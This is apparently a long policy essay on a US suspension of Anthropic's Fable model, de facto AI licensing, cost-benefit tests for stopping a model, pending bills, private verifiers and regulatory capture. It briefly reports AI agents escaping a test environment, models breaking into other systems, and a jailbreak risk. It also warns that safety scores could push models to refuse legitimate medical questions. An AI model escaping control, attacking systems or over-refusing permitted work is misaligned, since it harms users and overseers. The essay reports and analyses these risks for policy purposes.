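Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That is the number who could have used it, and few of them can have come to depend on it after three days. They could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most people lost only what Fable did better than those models.

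Businesses had more trouble. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that software could fail if it switched automatically to the newest model. A company could redirect the work to an older model, but might first have to check its promises to customers and its industry's rules. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when Anthropic suspended access. Lawfare, a legal news site, reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology start-up, sued the US government over the suspension later in June.

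These accounts identify who lost access, but none measures how much disruption this caused. Some of the disruption continued after Fable came back. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Because of the Amazon report, a programmer making a harmless request may now get an answer from a weaker model.

### Why critics call it licensing

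The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and showed it to a handful of companies. It did not let them photograph the document, so they have to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Unlike the tests, the framework is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

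Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access, which would also restrict the company's internal use of unreleased models. The framework excludes models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The final version also has no procedure for reporting incidents publicly.

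Developers can officially ignore these measures, but Adam Conner argues that they amount to a licensing system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He says no single step created the system, but the secret threshold, the review before release, and the example the government made of Anthropic did so together. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. The company got permission for a broad launch on about 8 July.

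Dean Ball, who proposed private certification of AI companies and briefly worked for the Trump administration, had predicted this when Trump signed the order. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball called the result involuntary licensing and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from the delay of GPT-5.6 that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

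Two officials have come close to agreeing with the critics. One told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. The other, Kessler, told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the process in the order. Developers who hear this will probably treat the review as compulsory.

The comparison with a licence is imperfect, however, and the difference does not favour the government. A licence normally protects the company that holds it, because an official who wants to revoke it must give a reason. Anthropic lost the model even though it had let the government test Fable's safeguards for weeks and says it had explicit approval for the release.

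### When a stop is worth its cost

Whatever legal form a stop takes, the authority considering it faces a comparison much like the earlier one between the cost of a safety check and the harm it prevents. A stop is worthwhile when d × L > B, where d is the amount by which the stop lowers the probability of harm, L is the size of the harm, and B is the benefit users lose in the meantime.

A hypothetical model has ten million users, each of whom gains an average of one dollar a day compared with using the next best model. Shutting it down would cost them $10 million a day, or $200 million over 20 days. Someone has found a jailbreak, and attackers have a 1 per cent chance of using it during those 20 days to do $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, half the cost of the shutdown, so shutting the model down completely would be a mistake.

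Now suppose the developer can switch off just the model's cybersecurity functions. This costs users 10 million dollars over the 20 days and removes only 80 per cent of the danger, because attackers may still find other ways in. The table compares the two measures at a 1 per cent and a 3 per cent chance of an attack.

| | Total shutdown | Limit on cybersecurity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost in 20 days | $200 million | $10 million |
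| Expected harm prevented at 1 per cent | $100 million | $80 million |
| Net result at 1 per cent | $100 million worse | $70 million better |
| Expected harm prevented at 3 per cent | $300 million | $240 million |
| Net result at 3 per cent | $100 million better | $230 million better |

At a 3 per cent chance of an attack, a total shutdown is better than doing nothing, and an official who compared only those two options would order it. The narrower limit is far better, because moving from it to a shutdown prevents another 60 million dollars of expected harm but costs another 190 million. The shutdown becomes the better choice only when the chance of an attack exceeds 9.5 per cent.

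A narrow limit takes time to build, though. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build its new safeguards and get the government's approval for them. In the example, a 3 per cent chance over 20 days means about 15 million dollars of expected harm a day, while a shutdown loses 10 million a day in benefit, so it makes sense to shut the model down until the limit is ready. At 1 per cent, the expected harm is only 5 million a day, so users should keep the model while the developer builds the limit.

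Anthropic's main objection concerns d. If attackers can get the same help from a rival's model, stopping Anthropic's prevents very little harm. If nine out of ten attacks would happen anyway, then at a 1 per cent risk the shutdown prevents 10 million dollars of expected harm instead of 100 million, and the narrow limit prevents 8 million. Neither is worth its cost. Anthropic and the government disagreed largely about d, and officials never published an estimate of it.

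Losses also vary widely around the average of one dollar a day. Suppose nine million of the users chat casually and each lose ten cents a day when they switch to another model. Another 900,000 use the model at work and lose four dollars each, and the remaining 100,000 depend on it heavily and lose 55 dollars each. The total is still 10 million dollars a day, but the heavy users, who are one per cent of all users, bear more than half of it. Over 20 days, a casual user loses two dollars and a heavy user loses 1,100.

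The narrow limit also spreads its cost unevenly. If 10,000 security specialists bear all of it, each loses 1,000 dollars, nearly as much as in a shutdown. Somebody who uses the model only to find flaws in a hospital's software is therefore hardly better off under the narrow limit, even though it is the best measure for society. The government made an exception for such users on 26 June, when its letter let the organisations named in an annex, and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). An exception like this cheaply removes some of the largest losses, but only for organisations that officials know about, and a small foreign clinic was unlikely to be on the list.

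### Discretion against fixed rules

Officials who use discretion can act quickly. Amazon gave its warning on a Thursday evening, and by late Friday nobody could use Fable. They can also act on intelligence they do not want to reveal. Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out this reasoning in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical merits later. Holding a hearing first would have given any attacker who already had the technique more time to use it.

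Fixed rules would have given Anthropic and its customers notice, reasons and an appeal. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, written for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) argues that the directive fell short of four traditional requirements of lawful government: people should be able to know the rules, they should know them before they act, officials should have clear authority, and officials should treat like cases alike. The public learned of the directive from Anthropic, nobody in the industry had expected export controls, the controls' legal reach was doubtful, and other companies with capable models received no letter. The administration responded to the last criticism that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and it later asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

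Discretion also leaves room for suspicion about motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials denied that this was connected to the Fable directive, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. This does not prove retaliation, but without a published standard, the government cannot easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

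The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules for the next case:

- The Commerce Department would publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.
- CAISI would evaluate the model, and the export bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding.
- The finding would have to show broad, continuing harm and reach the responsible committees of Congress within 48 hours.
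- An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

Some of the proposal's measures would have changed less than it suggests. The suspension lasted 19 days, so a 30-day limit would not have shortened it, and Congress would have received the finding after users had lost access. The published criteria and the appeal matter more, because with them Anthropic could have argued before an independent body that Amazon's finding fell below the threshold, instead of negotiating in private with the officials who had issued the order.

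If the criteria are published, a developer that knows the exact threshold can tune a model to score just below it, so the Atlantic Council's proposal would keep some technical details classified. The Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to a ban. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress raised a similar concern about the Fable directive. Without that information, the government may know too little to judge when to use its powers.

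Separate rules for the first days and the following weeks would resolve much of the conflict. The need for speed is a reason to act without advance notice, but it does not explain why the government gave no written reasons by the second week, when the models were already offline. Secrecy can justify withholding evidence from the public, but a judge or a congressional committee can examine it in private. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models under a law with a fair procedure, and bills now before Congress would create such a law.

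### Free speech

AI models write essays, summarise the news and answer questions about politics, so an official who can stop a model has some influence over what people read. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that this makes retaliation a greater danger than with other products. Although the Cato Institute generally dislikes approval systems such as the one for medicines, Londoño thinks the informal vetting of AI may be worse, because a drug regulator must at least give public reasons that a company can challenge. In October he warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that without clear rules, the government's power to punish AI companies endangers constitutionally protected expression.

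Conner fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of its release. China does this openly through its filing system, which includes a test of what models say about the state. The US administration has already issued an order against what it calls "woke AI".

Supporters of the directive can reply that the dispute was about help with hacking, not opinions, and that the changes Anthropic described affect cybersecurity requests. If a government could not stop a model because it also writes essays, it could not stop any general-purpose system, however dangerous. This is a good answer to the claim that the Fable directive was censorship, but a weaker one to Londoño's argument about what a future official could do with the same kind of letter. Requiring officials to put every change they demand in writing, and to let a court see it, would protect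 speech without slowing a response to a real attack.

### Whom the public trusts

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable was offline. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, 16 per cent preferred the company, and 35 per cent were unsure. Four in five supported federal authority to block a system "found to pose a risk". That wording assumes someone has already established the risk, which was the point in dispute over Fable. Thirty per cent trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe and 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more, but 56 per cent said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

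In a Pew Research Center survey four months earlier, 67 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). Slightly fewer, 59 per cent, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

The questions in the two surveys differed, and a person can consistently give both answers. Someone may expect officials to regulate badly and still prefer them to a company judging its own product. Supporting a power to stop models therefore does not mean approving of how a particular administration uses it. Pew's figures by party are consistent with this. Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, under Trump, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans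 it fell from 70 to 61.

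## Licensing by law, and who does the checking

Three bills under discussion in the US Congress in December 2026 would replace the summer's improvised controls with a written law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a developer needs permission for every release.

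### The three bills

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, wrote the draft SAFE AI Act. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against outsiders, which could cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues point out that this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

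Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would require a licence to release any advanced model, and independent verifiers would test the models. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan introduced an earlier version in July with Republican Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised one. The July version set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, 30 times the Californian maximum.

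| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft, 2 December | Announced 3 December | Summary released 19 November |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| Condition for release | The model meets government safety standards | The regulator approves the model | No binding federal safety standard |
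| What the government can block | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Any advanced model without approval | Dangerous models |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, routine testing would begin around September 2028. Until then, the government could stop a model without having inspectors who knew much about it. The other two bills rely on verifiers that barely exist yet, so the regulator would have to write licensing rules and approve several firms before checks could begin. All three bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

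An ordinary licensing law would give developers a better route to court than Anthropic had in June. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a company can usually ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision as arbitrary or unlawful, but Congress exempted export controls from that part of the Act. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the November announcement by the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, promises "due process" but does not describe an appeal. A useful appeal would have to end within weeks, because a lawsuit can easily take a year and the blocked model may be obsolete by then.

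### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

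Anthropic's $1 billion threshold is high. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, but nothing publicly known about the break-in suggests damage near that amount. A law with this threshold would also need to specify whether it applies to possible or expected damage. In the earlier example of a shutdown, attackers had a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The possible damage is ten times the threshold, while the expected damage, $100 million, is a tenth of it.

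Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is probably true, because the export controls used against Fable have no threshold like the draft's. But some limit on officials' discretion is reasonable, and critics with no stake in Anthropic asked for published criteria after the Fable suspension. Anthropic's draft is weak mainly because of where it sets the limit.

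In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

The wait would give evaluators time to find faults in a model before it influences its successor. If a developer produces a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait that adds its full length would stretch the cycle to about nine months. A law would prevent a developer from losing ground to American rivals by waiting, but not to foreign ones. The SAFE AI Act would give officials more discretion, allowing them to limit the growth of abilities instead of applying a fixed waiting period.

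### Government evaluators or private verifiers

A government evaluator does not depend on AI companies for business. One stationed inside a company can also follow a model through months of development, ask engineers about odd results and notice when a team skips a test. Nuclear power offers a precedent, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

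AI evaluators could grow close to their host companies much sooner, partly because those companies can offer them much better-paid jobs. An evaluator who hopes to join the company next year has a reason not to annoy it. A ban on taking such a job for a year or two would reduce this temptation but also make evaluators harder to recruit.

Money is the more immediate obstacle. In *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory testing before release, the think tank Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers it too small to assess models systematically. Split evenly among five leading developers, the budget comes to $3 million each. If one specialist costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, CAISI could afford six per developer, provided it spent money on nothing else.

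The small number of frontier developers is an argument for public testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a comment on a plan for private assessors, points out that somebody would have to build this industry from scratch. It suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five companies to examine. Private verifiers make more sense if hundreds of developers need checking.

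Another argument for private verifiers is that they could develop better tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article defending an early draft of the FRONTIER Act, argues against simply having Congress fund CAISI on the grounds that "the tests don't exist yet". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, expects a competitive market to produce better methods than fixed rules would, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Several firms trying different methods may well find faults that a single agency misses. But public testers can also invent methods, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent.

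The options can be combined. Schiff wrote in September of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), so a private verifier could also work on site at the developer. A government team that repeats some of the verifiers' tests would need fewer people than one that does all the testing, and it could identify careless verifiers.

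### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private checkers owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who also wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes a system in which private firms write the detailed rules as well as check whether developers follow them.

It works in four steps:

- The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious errors in medical advice.
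- It licenses private regulators that can show their methods are likely to achieve this outcome.
- Every developer in the field has to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one and may switch.
- The government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke the licence of one whose clients miss the target.

For the invented asthma chatbot, one private regulator might require a doctor to review a sample of conversations every week, while another might run thousands of simulated patients through the chatbot each night. If simulated patients catch more errors for less money, developers will move to the second regulator, and competing regulators will copy its method. Officials need to know how to count dangerous answers but not how best to prevent them.

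Developers may also move to whichever regulator is most lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that every private regulator must achieve the same outcome, so one that is too lenient will eventually lose its licence. This argument is persuasive for frequent harms. If a chatbot advises thousands of patients every day, a bad regulator's results will show within weeks.

Rare catastrophes are much harder to regulate this way. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, which is far too high. The chance that none of them causes one in five years is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 per cent. A regulator that did nothing would probably have a perfect record when its licence came up for renewal. The government would have to judge regulators by indirect measures, such as how quickly outsiders can break a model's safeguards. Officials would then need much of the technical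 knowledge the scheme was supposed to spare them.

How the government rewards private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies pay best. In the model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour worked badly. Companies adjusted to how hard the regulators looked, so regulators gained little from developing better methods. The paper recommends paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught, which again requires a government that can check for itself.

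### When a company picks and pays its checker

The companies in the White House accord choose their own auditors, and Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment does not depend on the results. This condition addresses only part of the conflict of interest, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report can still lose the next contract.

Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for six years, so the contract is worth $30 million. It then finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, there is an even chance that the developer will replace it, an expected loss of $15 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that the regulator will find out and cancel a licence worth $100 million, an expected loss of $5 million, which is $10 million less than the expected loss from reporting.

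In general, a checker gains by staying silent when r × V is greater than q × P, where r is the chance of losing the client after an honest report, V is the value of the remaining contract, q is the chance that somebody discovers the silence, and P is the penalty. Each of the usual remedies changes one of these quantities.

If the state assigns verifiers, the developer cannot dismiss one for an honest report, so r falls to zero. The state can still collect the fee from the developer. But officials might assign someone incompetent, and verifiers who do not have to win clients may have less reason to improve.

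Rotation lowers V. In the example, a verifier with only one year left on its contract expects to lose $2.5 million by reporting honestly, and would be worse off staying silent. But the verifier still gains from silence while more than two years remain, so the terms would have to be short. A verifier of frontier models may need months to understand a developer's systems, and short terms waste much of that effort.

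Liability raises the penalty, P, by making the verifier pay for harm it should have prevented. In the example, the total penalty would have to exceed $300 million, which a small firm could not pay. Shavell's point about companies without enough assets applies to verifiers as much as to developers, and verifiers are likely to be smaller. Repeat tests by the government would instead raise q, the chance of discovery. If they raised that chance from 5 to more than 15 per cent, the existing penalty would be enough.

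An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes can work. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as exceeding the limit for particles, when 59 per cent did. In a study of 473 factories, the researchers and the state regulator changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had another team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

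The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Its findings may also not fully apply to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney and get a comparable figure, but two competent teams testing a model for hacking ability may disagree because they used different methods.

AI verifiers may also have very few clients. If only five developers must hire verifiers, a verifier that works for two of them could lose half its income by offending one. Rules under the *FRONTIER Act* might help. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the July version required the regulator to write conflict-of-interest and funding requirements and to define when a verifier loses its licence. The regulator could use these powers to have the state assign verifiers to developers, but it would be better for Congress to decide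 something this important itself.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has for decades let aircraft manufacturers' own employees do part of the work of certifying aircraft on the government's behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role. Boeing paid their salaries, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

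The House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, described strong commercial pressure on the certification. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the plane without giving their pilots simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if that training was needed. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more training. An employee who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests agreed. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

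Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful. According to a timeline by the US transportation department's inspector general (2020), some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. By late 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans. Its engineers therefore had little chance of noticing that an earlier safety assessment no longer described the aircraft.

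This failure is the most relevant one for the bills in Congress because AI developers modify their products far more often than aircraft makers do. A verifier can approve a model in March and know nothing about the version customers use in June. The July FRONTIER Act left the regulator to define a "substantial modification" of a model. If the definition is too narrow, a developer can make the equivalent of Boeing's change without a new test, but if it covers every weekly adjustment, the verifiers will never finish testing.

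Employees may be the only people who know that a company has misled its checker, so they need a way to report it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July bill for giving whistleblowers no channel for reporting a violation.

The Boeing case is weaker evidence against delegating checks to independent verifiers than against delegating them to a developer's own staff. An independent verifier has other clients, its staff do not depend on the developer for promotion, and the developer cannot order them to meet a launch date. Delegation had also worked fairly well before the Boeing case. US passenger airlines went from 2009 to 2018 without a passenger dying in an accident, and an expert committee advising the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system, including delegation, was effective.

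The FAA also did not do well when the decision was entirely its own. After the Lion Air crash, its staff estimated that without a repair the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the crash in Ethiopia, later than China and the European Union did. Government evaluators inside an AI company could likewise find a grave danger, and their superiors could still decide that the product was too important to stop.

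Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Lawmakers evidently thought the government could not replace 1,500 specialists. There are about five frontier AI developers, so AI regulators have a better chance of avoiding relying on company employees, provided they hire before the industry grows.

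### Regulatory capture

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal outcome. A rule can be worth millions to a few companies and cost each consumer only a few cents, so the companies lobby hard for it while consumers barely notice.

Licensing is especially useful to established companies because it can keep newcomers out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run a major airline, received 79 applications from would-be entrants between 1950 and 1974 and approved none. Existing airlines could oppose an application by arguing that the public did not need another carrier. Congress began deregulating the industry in 1978, and new airlines soon appeared.

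An AI licence could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $40 billion, but 20 per cent for a newcomer with revenue of $100 million. If approval takes three months and the newcomer spends $10 million a month before it has anything to sell, the delay costs it another $30 million. The large developer can sell its previous model while it waits.

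Companies have sometimes asked for such rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the Fable suspension, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to ask for evidence from somebody else, but it does not make the rule wrong, since a company that takes expensive precautions will want its rivals to take them too.

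Adam Thierer raises a broader concern in his essay for the R Street Institute, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The essay mainly attacks government ownership of AI companies, which none of the three bills proposes. He argues that markets discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials with a stake in the industry would choose which companies and technical solutions to support. The argument also has some force against a licensing office, because an official who approves familiar safety methods more readily than new ones influences which technology survives. Thierer does accept generally applicable regulations as an alternative to ownership.

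On the left, the journalist Timothy Noah wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for denying that any is needed. Noah fears weak rules, while Sacks and Thierer worry more about burdensome ones. Anthropic's October draft supports Noah's concern more than theirs, because a high threshold for blocking a model mostly protects companies that already have powerful models to release, whereas a bill designed to shut out newcomers would probably have demanded more of everybody.

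### Protecting newcomers

A size threshold is the simplest protection for small companies. The July FRONTIER Act covered only companies that spend heavily on AI research and development. Supporters explain in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that this would let smaller companies build their products without federal paperwork. In the example above, the newcomer would not have to spend the $20 million until it was large enough to afford it.

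However, spending is an imperfect measure of danger. A small company that finds a cheaper training method could build a dangerous model and stay below the threshold. The July bill let the regulator revise the coverage thresholds, which would help it respond to such a company. That power would also give large developers a reason to lobby for a lower threshold, which would burden their smaller competitors. Requiring the regulator to publish the evidence for any change would make such lobbying easier to spot.

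Published criteria also protect a newcomer that does need a licence. The airline board had to decide whether a new service was required by "public convenience and necessity", a phrase vague enough to justify almost any refusal. An AI regulator could instead publish the dangers it tests for, the level of safeguards it expects and its deadline for a decision. A newcomer that met the standard but was refused a licence could then show a court that the refusal was unjustified. The regulator can disclose what counts as a passing result while keeping its test questions confidential.

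Defenders of state control also point out that companies have even more influence when there is no regulator to capture. Jacobs argued this when introducing the outline of the SAFE AI Act, complaining that companies "write their own rules" while their models break into other companies' systems. A captured regulator might do no better than the six signatories of the White House accord, but voters, courts and journalists can challenge it in more ways than they can challenge a private agreement.

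This is a strong reply to Noah's fear that companies will write weak rules, but it is less reassuring to a newcomer. Such a company can ignore the six companies' standards, however self-serving they are, and release its model, but under the MONITOR Act it would need a licence.

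## One standard for people with different needs

A national rule on what chatbots may say about medicines applies to both a nurse who needs an exact dose and a teenager who might take an overdose. Many critics of central authority conclude that a distant official cannot serve both. Their theory is about what officials can know and do, so anyone can check it against actual laws. If it is right, uniform rules should do the most damage where people's needs differ and one person's choice hardly affects anybody else, and the least where a careless choice endangers everybody. A central rule that served an unusual minority well would count against the theory.

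### What officials cannot see

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the theory its best-known form in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he argued against central planning of the economy. He wrote that experts can gather scientific knowledge in one place, but much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and only the people in those circumstances have it. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. By the time this information reached a ministry, it would usually be too late to use it.

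Statistics do not solve the problem. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* points out that officials who compile them have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, which may matter a great deal for a specific decision. An authority that learns that 2 per cent of a medical chatbot's answers are dangerous will still not know that one patient lives two hours from the nearest hospital and should leave home earlier than the standard advice suggests.

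Hayek also recognised that people making local decisions need to know about distant events, and he thought prices supplied this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never hear about the mine. Prices are a poor source of knowledge about AI safety. Users can't learn from the price of a chatbot subscription that the model is poor at recognising asthma attacks, and the price leaves out most of the harm to third parties. Hayek's argument therefore supports letting users decide about their own circumstances, but it gives little reason to make them judge a model's hidden faults, which a testing laboratory can find more easily.

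In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes what happens when officials reshape the world to match their records. He tells how foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony measured forests by their timber, then planted new ones that were easy to measure, with a single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and mixture of species that kept the soil fertile. Villagers also lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that the foresters had never recorded.

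A safety score could affect AI in a similar way. If an authority passes every model that refuses 95 per cent of dangerous questions about medicines, developers will train their models to refuse, and the models may also refuse a hospice nurse's legitimate questions, which the score does not count. But Scott blamed the worst disasters he described on simplification combined with planners' excessive faith in their own science, a state willing to use force and a public too weak to resist. He accepted that governments need simplified records to help people as well as to tax them. A rule on chatbots is less dangerous than the plans behind those disasters if users can challenge it and lawmakers can amend it.

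### When a single rule is better

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates compared a public service that each district sets for itself with one that a central government sets at the same level everywhere. Under his decentralisation theorem, levels suited to each district make people at least as well off as any uniform level, and usually better off, if the central government cannot provide the service more cheaply and no district's choice affects the others.

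Suppose two groups of equal size want different rules for chatbots. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, one wants 2 and the other wants 8, and each group's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the actual rule. Under a single rule of 5, each group loses 3², or 9, and the total of 18 is the lowest any single rule can achieve. Separate rules of 2 and 8 would reduce the total loss to zero.

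Now suppose that a lax rule for the first group harms the second, perhaps because fraudsters use the chatbots it allows to cheat everybody, and that any rule of 5 or above prevents this harm, H. Separate rules then cause harm H, so the uniform rule is better only when H exceeds 18.

The two groups could also agree on a minimum of 5 and leave each other free to be stricter. The group that wants 8 would keep its 8, while the other would lose 9.

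| Arrangement | Loss to the group that wants 2 | Loss to the group that wants 8 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules of 2 and 8 | 0 | H | H |
| Uniform rule of 5 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Minimum of 5, with freedom to be stricter | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The minimum is better than separate rules once H exceeds 9, and on these figures it is always better than the uniform rule. *Tobin Meets Oates* reaches a related result for public services. When people care about what others receive, a common minimum with local additions is, for a range of such preferences, more efficient than any other system the paper analyses. The table omits the extra cost to companies that may have to follow two rules instead of one under a minimum. If that cost exceeds 9, the uniform rule is better than the minimum.

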